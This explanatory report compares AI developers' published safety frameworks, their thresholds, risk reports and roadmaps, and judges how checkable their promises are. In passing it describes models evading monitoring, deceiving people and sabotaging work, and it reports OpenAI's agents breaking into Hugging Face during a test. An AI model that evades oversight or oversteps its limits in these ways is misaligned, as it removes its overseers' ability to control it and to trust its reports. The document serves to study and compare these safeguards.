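# What AI developers' published safety frameworks promise and how far it can be checked

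## What is an AI safety framework, and when is a promise in it formalised?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do about any it finds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, named after "frontier models", the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

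The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a high bar for "severe" harm, defining it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic (2023) used similar figures in its first policy. Because the bar is so high, the frameworks cover few dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common dangers were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research itself. Companies mostly deal with misinformation, bias and privacy in other documents, though a few, such as Cohere, include discriminatory outputs in their frameworks.

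A system card covers one model. The developer publishes it when that model comes out, and it describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework stays in force from one model to the next and contains the rules that those tests help to apply. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these appear every three to six months and cover all its public models together, along with some that it uses only internally.

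A safety framework covers what the company should do, while OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls its constitution describe how a model should behave. If a user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, the Model Spec bears on how the model should answer, while the framework bears on whether the company should have tested the model for that knowledge, whether it should have released the model, and what other safeguards there should be in case the model answers anyway.

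### Why developers write them

Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost. A framework is a plan for what to do if an AI model turns out to have such an ability. The company makes the plan before it has a finished model and a launch date it wants to keep.

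*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, adds several practical arguments for such commitments. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what should happen if it arrives, since those who think it is far off expect the commitments to require little more than some testing. Engineers know which protections the company will need and can start building them. Governments get a trial run of rules they might later impose. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", because a company that may not train its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it.

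These arguments come from people who wanted frameworks to spread. The Carnegie primer was written by someone who had helped develop the idea and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. The arguments explain why a sensible company might write a framework, but they are not evidence that frameworks reduce risk. Since 2026, the law has also required some developers to have one.

### The if-then logic

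Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. If a model has a stated dangerous ability, then the developer must have stated safeguards in place before going on with work or release. The Carnegie primer follows one example from beginning to end.

The danger in the example is that a model could give expert advice on weapons. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that could coach a novice through the work, answering questions and spotting mistakes, would greatly increase that number. The company next sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must act. In the example, a model reaches the threshold if it can advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

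The company then has to find out whether its model is close to that level. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and compare how many in each group made a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert give advice by chat in place of the model, to learn at which points advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick tests for models. The most common tests in 2024 were even simpler sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

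Such questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. This became a practical problem in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). None of the three had shown that its model could give such help.

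Tests can also miss abilities that better prompting, extra tools or a little more training would bring out. Companies usually allow for this with a buffer, which means they act when a model comes near the threshold, before it gets there. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power that a model would have taken to train without any improvement in training methods), and it aimed to have its tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would be at about four sixths of the dangerous level by the next, so the company would still catch it in time. This works only if the buffer really is sixfold, and Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

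If the model in the Carnegie example reaches the threshold, the company needs two kinds of safeguards. First, it must offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. This is hard because people keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get past a model's refusals. Second, it must guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can train the refusals away. If the company cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near.

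Safeguards leave some risk, which someone has to assess before deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's procedure. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends a decision to the company's leadership. This last step, judging the remaining risk, is also the least developed. Bengio and colleagues found that companies lacked clear methods for specifying how much risk is acceptable or for linking a given capability to a given amount of risk.

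### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Anthropic was the first major AI company to act on it. Version 1.0 of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and set out "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program belonged to the first level. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, belonged to the second, which was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe. The third was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate unaided.

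Anthropic did not define the policy's fourth level, but promised to do so before training any model at the third. It described this as "building the airplane while flying it". The policy's firmest commitments were to pause training whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic put one member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, with a report to the board every quarter, and required the board's approval for any change. In an emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, the company could envisage loosening the rules substantially, in consultation with governments.

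Governments took up the idea of safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before that summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

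The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in the policy archive AGORA, follows the if-then pattern closely. Companies were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. Signatories had more freedom over outside checks. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. The commitments were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for signatories that fail to act on them.

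METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed twelve frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. Six signatories had published none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

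METR found nine elements that recur in these documents: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, arrangements for accountability, and a procedure for updating the framework. All twelve companies' frameworks included deployment safeguards, accountability and updating. Nine included capability thresholds, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

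### Five parts of a formalised promise

A count like METR's shows whether a framework mentions a subject, but not how much the company has promised about it. xAI is among the nine companies with capability thresholds, yet the passage METR quotes describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say more generally that frameworks differ a great deal in how enforceable they are, even though they are the most detailed voluntary risk management that AI companies have.

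Promises have to be compared sentence by sentence. A promise is formalised to the degree that it states a trigger, an action, a responsible person, a record that others can see, and a consequence for failure. An if-then commitment states only the trigger and the action. Without a named person, nobody is accountable for a missed step. Without a record, outsiders have to take the company's word that it kept the promise, and without a consequence, the company loses little by breaking it. A fully formalised promise can still be a poor one, for example if the company sets the threshold far too high.

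OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements and published in May 2026, contains a vague statement about outside advice: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". The sentence names an action, but "may" makes it optional, so OpenAI would keep its word even if it consulted no one. No event makes consultation mandatory. OpenAI mentions that it might want outsiders to stress-test its safeguards when a model approaches a higher risk tier, but it does not commit to asking them even then. It also makes no one responsible for asking, does not promise to publish what the experts say, and sets no consequence for not asking.

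Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, contains a specific promise about models the company uses internally. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or from automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed in public. The trigger and the action are clear, and the published analysis serves as the record. The rule doesn't name a responsible person, but elsewhere the policy makes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer answerable for carrying out the whole document.

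The consequence is the weakest part. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish, and the company must investigate, correct what it confirms and update the board every quarter. But it sets no fixed penalty, and for serious cases it says only that it "may" tell the public. The trigger also has a weakness, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic itself reaches its conclusion, and an outsider who sees the analysis appear cannot independently verify when that was.

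Each document contains both kinds of sentence, so this is not a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update to its framework, and anyone can check whether it meets that deadline. Anthropic sets public safety goals and writes that it "will strive" not to lower them merely because it has failed to reach them.

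## What have companies published since December 2025?

For most of 2025, a company with a safety framework published it as a single document. Since December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each spread this material across several documents, partly because new laws in California and the European Union impose requirements that the companies' own policies do not cover.

Companies have published four kinds of document. A standing policy sets out the rules a company applies to successive models. A compliance document explains how the company meets particular laws. A risk report gives the company's own estimate of how dangerous its models were on a given date, with their safeguards in place. A roadmap lists safety work the company wants to finish, with target dates. Anthropic publishes all four, and OpenAI publishes a standing policy and a compliance document.

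The table lists the main documents of eight American developers. The dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The dates for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia come from the March 2025 version of METR's index, and these companies may have revised their frameworks since. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

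| Company | Document | Version and date | Risks covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, from 8 July 2026; still the newest on 2 December | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Second report, 14 August 2026 | At least those in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |
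| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals as of 19 October 2026 | Work on security, safeguards, alignment and public policy | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, sabotage by AI, loss of control | Legal compliance |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025; still in use in May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Voluntary |
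| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Legal compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Updated by June 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, misalignment | Voluntary in origin |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Fuller version by June 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Voluntary in origin |
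| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025; updated by June 2026 | Malicious use, loss of control | Voluntary in origin |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Published by March 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Voluntary |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Published by March 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Voluntary |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Published by March 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Voluntary |

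### Standing policies and compliance documents

SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic set out its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework contains a tiered system for judging how capable a model is in each area of risk. It also describes Anthropic's safeguards and how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

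Much of this came from practices that Anthropic already followed, so the company explained why it wanted two documents. It said it would use the compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework do not cover the same dangers. Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which appear in the compliance framework. Anthropic's summary of that framework leaves out automated research. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation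 of global systems, and leaves the legal definitions to the compliance documents. Readers may therefore need both documents to find out how Anthropic deals with a particular danger.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, dated May 2025, with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. Earlier versions listed the controls that a model would need at each level of ability. For future models, Anthropic now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It also separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, a change that critics regard as a retreat from its earlier promises to pause. Anthropic introduced the risk reports and the roadmap with this version.

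Four revisions followed in little more than three months:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated AI research. Some readers had taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, when Anthropic meant a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic also spelled out that it remained free to pause development in cases where the policy did not require it.
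- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board. The trust can now ask for an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for analysing a single model between risk reports.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) revised the automated research threshold again. It also reduced the number of staff who must receive the complete risk report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and required Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version.

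Anthropic keeps the older versions on its website, with marked-up copies showing what changed in each of these revisions. In March 2026 it published the internal policy under which staff can report suspected breaches. It had expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, which AI providers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers risk assessment and reduction, reports on individual models, security, incidents, advice from outside experts and updates to the framework itself. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document applies the relevant parts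 of that approach to specific legal duties.

Whether SB 53, the EU rules and the Frontier Governance Framework apply to a model depends partly on how much computing power went into it. The older Preparedness Framework has no such condition, so OpenAI could apply it to a dangerous model that falls below the legal limits. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wants to be able to change its own policy as the science and its practices develop.

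OpenAI has described some of its newer safeguards outside both documents. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI wrote in a post afterward that it had paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code, and was raising security standards where it trains and tests models. It said that meeting those standards had delayed its research and cost a great deal. The post describes OpenAI's response to one event and is not a standing policy that sets rules for future ones.

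### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its trouble applying one of its thresholds. Under version 2 of its policy, once a model could automate enough AI research, Anthropic had to write a detailed case about the risks of that model pursuing its own aims. By the time it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company found it hard to say confidently that its models were still below that threshold. It decided to stop relying on that judgement alone and promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

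In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy made risk reports a regular requirement and expanded their scope from one danger in one model to several dangers across many models. The first report under the new rules, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, is more than a hundred pages long.

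A risk report contains much of the same evidence as a system card, but it must reach a conclusion about the company's models as a whole. For each danger, Anthropic must give evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, list the safeguards, discuss how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and send it to the board and the trust.

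In these reports, Anthropic must also discuss any noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from its description in the previous report. It must do the same for missed roadmap goals and for decisions it made between reports to start using a model internally.

The misalignment chapter of the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives an example of such an argument, built from eight numbered claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the misalignment it already knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Further claims cover models that behave badly only in certain situations, the chance that safeguards would stop the harm, and people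 who deliberately train a model to have bad aims.

Two of the eight claims rest on smaller ones. To argue that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, for example, Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. It rates some of this evidence as fairly weak by itself, and says the experiments make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The chapter ends its main argument with a section on limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the whole assessment.

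Anthropic published this second report on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Besides making safety arguments, Anthropic disclosed in the report that for eleven months it had run conversations with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web covered the disclosure under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers could not have learned this from a standing policy, which describes only what the company intends to do.

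### The roadmap of goals

Anthropic set the first goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 February 2026. It calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress. All full-time staff, the board and the trust can see the complete roadmap, and the public gets a version with sensitive details removed. Anthropic hopes that a public deadline will push departments to work together on projects that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

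The goals are much more specific than the policy. In one, Anthropic said it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, stated how it would judge success, and said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal. By October 2026 it had built an automated system and tested it against three generations of its filters for biological weapons, using eight questions from the bounty programme. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic marked the goal as complete and removed it.

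Other goals had a less tidy end. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, includes these three:

- **Data retention.** Some customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic planned an internal report on the subject by 1 April 2026 and finished it on 29 March. It then decided not to set a follow-up goal, because it had already begun a larger project and thought that other internal processes would keep the work moving.
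- **Extreme security.** Anthropic wanted to know what its research would look like, and how much slower it would be, under security strict enough to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. It moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to make room for more urgent security work. In October it said that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had not given the physical security controls the attention it first planned.
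- **Claude's constitution.** Anthropic promised to check systematically, by 1 October 2026, whether its training data agreed with the constitution. It tried this on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. On 19 October it retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals are most useful.

After those changes, five goals with deadlines remained. Anthropic wants to make most of the improvements on a long list of security measures by 1 July 2027. By 1 January 2027, it wants a system that can investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development, which AI will check for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. The other two goals are policy proposals: one on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026,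 and one on controlling the pace of AI development, due a month later. Anthropic no longer has an alignment goal with a deadline, only a general plan to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

Anthropic has also made promises that are in neither its policy nor its roadmap. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company committed in the autumn to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and that this work has begun. He also proposes five principles for AI legislation and describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". The Responsible Scaling Policy had not changed by 2 December. It provides for outside reviewers of risk reports, but not for evaluators working inside the company.

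### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and models that the company uses only internally. Meta's gives more detail on how the company identifies risks and how each might lead to harm, and adds provisions on loss of control. xAI updated its earlier draft, but the institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing a model.

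Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia published their frameworks around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The other four companies on METR's list (Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42) are smaller developers.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code puts human control ahead of a model's capability and of finishing the task. For example, a model must let people shut it down and must give up on a task that it could complete only by getting around the rules. Because the code sets rules for how models behave, it is closer to OpenAI's Model Spec than to a safety framework. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

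### Developers without a framework

At least two of the six Seoul signatories that METR found without a framework in 2025 still had no full one in mid-2026: Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral, the leading European developer. The Future of Life Institute urged Mistral to publish "a full safety framework and governance structure". The most recent evidence on the other four (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute) is METR's December 2025 list, which includes none of them.

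Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and the institute found no published framework from either. Chinese developers do some safety work, however. Alibaba divides it between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and Z.ai has some arrangements for handling incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. The institute's reviewers thought that Alibaba's and Z.ai's ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and they criticised Z.ai for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. The index does not cover Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

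DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have also made joint promises by signing China's AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul text, according to a Carnegie article that METR lists. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published it in July 2025 as a model for developers in general, so it commits only the companies that adopt it.

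## What has to happen before a framework requires action?

A framework requires a company to act once the company concludes that a model has reached a threshold. Before that, the company decides how severe a harm must be for the framework to cover it, and what a model would need to be able to do to cause such a harm. It then judges whether a particular model can do that. Companies publish a fair amount about the harms and the abilities, but much less about how they judge whether a model has those abilities.

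### How severe is "severe"?

OpenAI defines severe harm differently in two documents. The Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The lower figures match those in SB 53, and xAI (2025) reprints the legal definition in its framework. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It covers harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

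The lower bar did not change which capabilities a model must have before OpenAI acts. For weapons, the upper two tiers of the compliance document repeat the "High" and "Critical" levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are very similar. A model that taught novices to make a known biological weapon could cause 60 deaths or 60,000, so the same capability description can fit both definitions.

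The definition has more effect on which dangers OpenAI covers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Persuasion reappears in the compliance document as "harmful manipulation", a term from the EU Code of Practice.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of the company's framework, sets other conditions besides scale. There must be a plausible path to the danger, people must not already be able to bring it about without general-purpose AI, and the damage must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI uses much the same conditions, partly borrowed from Meta, and adds that it must be able to measure the relevant ability. These conditions may therefore exclude harms that build up slowly or that society can partly repair, which Meta leaves to its other safety processes.

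None of these definitions includes a probability. OpenAI says it weighs both the likelihood and size of a harm, but its rules for accepting risk contain no figure for the chance of harm it would tolerate.

### From a harm to a threshold

Meta's framework is the easiest to follow from harm to threshold. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as deaths or huge financial losses after attackers exploit unknown flaws in popular software. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, then work out a "threat scenario" that could lead there. In the scenario for this example, AI cheaply finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Staff then list the abilities a model would need and design tests for them.

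A model reaches Meta's "high" threshold if releasing it could substantially contribute to any such scenario. It reaches "critical" if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one, or if releasing it would enable a scenario that would otherwise be impossible and Meta cannot reduce the risk. In the previous version, which METR quotes, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The new wording should also cover a model that makes an attack much easier without being the only way to carry it out.

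Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. Each "Critical Capability Level" is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the main ways the company foresees. When Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels, it explained that they are meant for the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" for some significant but less than severe risks that may appear in weaker models.

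Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. If they compared it with the best model already on sale, each new model would add little danger, and the total could grow large over many releases without any model crossing a threshold. OpenAI therefore measures help with weapons against the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

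The table compares what a model must be able to do before the frameworks of five companies require action. For Anthropic, it covers only the voluntary policy. xAI (2026) names four areas of risk in its latest framework, dated 30 June 2026, but publishes no level of ability for any of them.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; separately, replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats; at the top tier, helps experts create new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially contributes to one of several scenarios, from small unskilled groups to well-funded experts | Covered, no published level |
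| Cyberattack | No threshold | Removes the limits on how far small groups can scale attacks; at the top tier, attacks well-defended systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially contributes to cheap break-ins, exploits for popular software or mass scams | Covered, no published level |
| Loss of control | People rely on the AI so heavily, and it has such access and skill, that serious sabotage is plausible | Works at expert level and evades monitoring (exploratory) | Is stealthy and aware enough that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | Contributes to Meta losing the ability to test models before release or monitor them in use | Covered, no published level |
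| AI that speeds up AI research | Replaces all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; at the top level, makes progress five times as fast (Preparedness Framework) | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any Google team working on AI capabilities | Part of loss of control: new abilities appear faster than Meta can test them | No separate area |
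| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered, no published tiers | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | Not one of the three main areas | Covered, no published level |

The companies' thresholds are most alike for biological and chemical weapons, where four of the five describe who the model would help and with what. They differ most on loss of control. Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use an AI system as well as on what it can do, so the company could reach it by giving an existing model more access. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the model's own abilities, while Meta's depends on whether the company's controls still work. Meta reasons that many different catastrophes would require the same failures of control, and that it can examine its controls today without predicting every catastrophe. Meta announced this new part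 of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*.

The risks a company tests for do not always match those listed in its framework. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assessed that model for harmful manipulation in April. The framework then in force had only two major categories, malicious use and loss of control, and xAI did not make manipulation a separate area until June.

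### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's compliance document has three tiers for each of three dangers. At the lowest cyber tier, a model offers no more than public resources do, or gives some technical help with known methods of attack. At tier 2, it substantially strengthens small organisations by removing whatever limits the scale of their attacks, for example by running an entire attack against a reasonably well-defended target. At tier 3, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches tier 3 if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

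A model is in the lowest weapons tier if it is little better than a search engine or gives experts only minor help. Tier 2 covers models that give meaningful help to novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. That help might be like talking to a specialist who can spot what went wrong in an experiment. A model reaches tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents listed by the CDC, the American public health agency. It also reaches tier 3 if it can use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

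The upper two of these "CBRN" tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI says it cannot fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting, because much of the knowledge needed for a working weapon is classified and the materials are hard to obtain. It promises more research on nuclear and radiological risks, but has not said what a model would have to do to trigger action on them.

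For loss of control, a tier 1 model completes complicated tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations under heavy prompting. A tier 2 model does roughly what an expert can do on long projects. It can also reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and OpenAI could no longer use monitoring to rule out that it was evading human control. A tier 2 model would be good at hiding what it can do, so tests would become less reliable at the level they need to detect.

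OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, and says they may change substantially. Its approach to manipulation is also exploratory. It publishes no tiers for manipulation, so its framework describes no ability to manipulate people that would make OpenAI hold back a model. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing beforehand.

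METR notes that the EU Code of Practice calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their descriptions contain no scores. Whether a model has reached a tier therefore depends on how the company connects the descriptions to test results.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has reached a tier

Before release, OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure danger indirectly, for example by asking the model how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it.

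A low score is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, run at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

When the proxies are not enough, OpenAI can gather evidence that takes more time and money to collect. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful that help is. OpenAI can also consult other experts or have outsiders run larger studies, including experiments in biology laboratories.

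Safety margins can also affect when a framework requires action. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is cautious, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and does not promise to do it every time.

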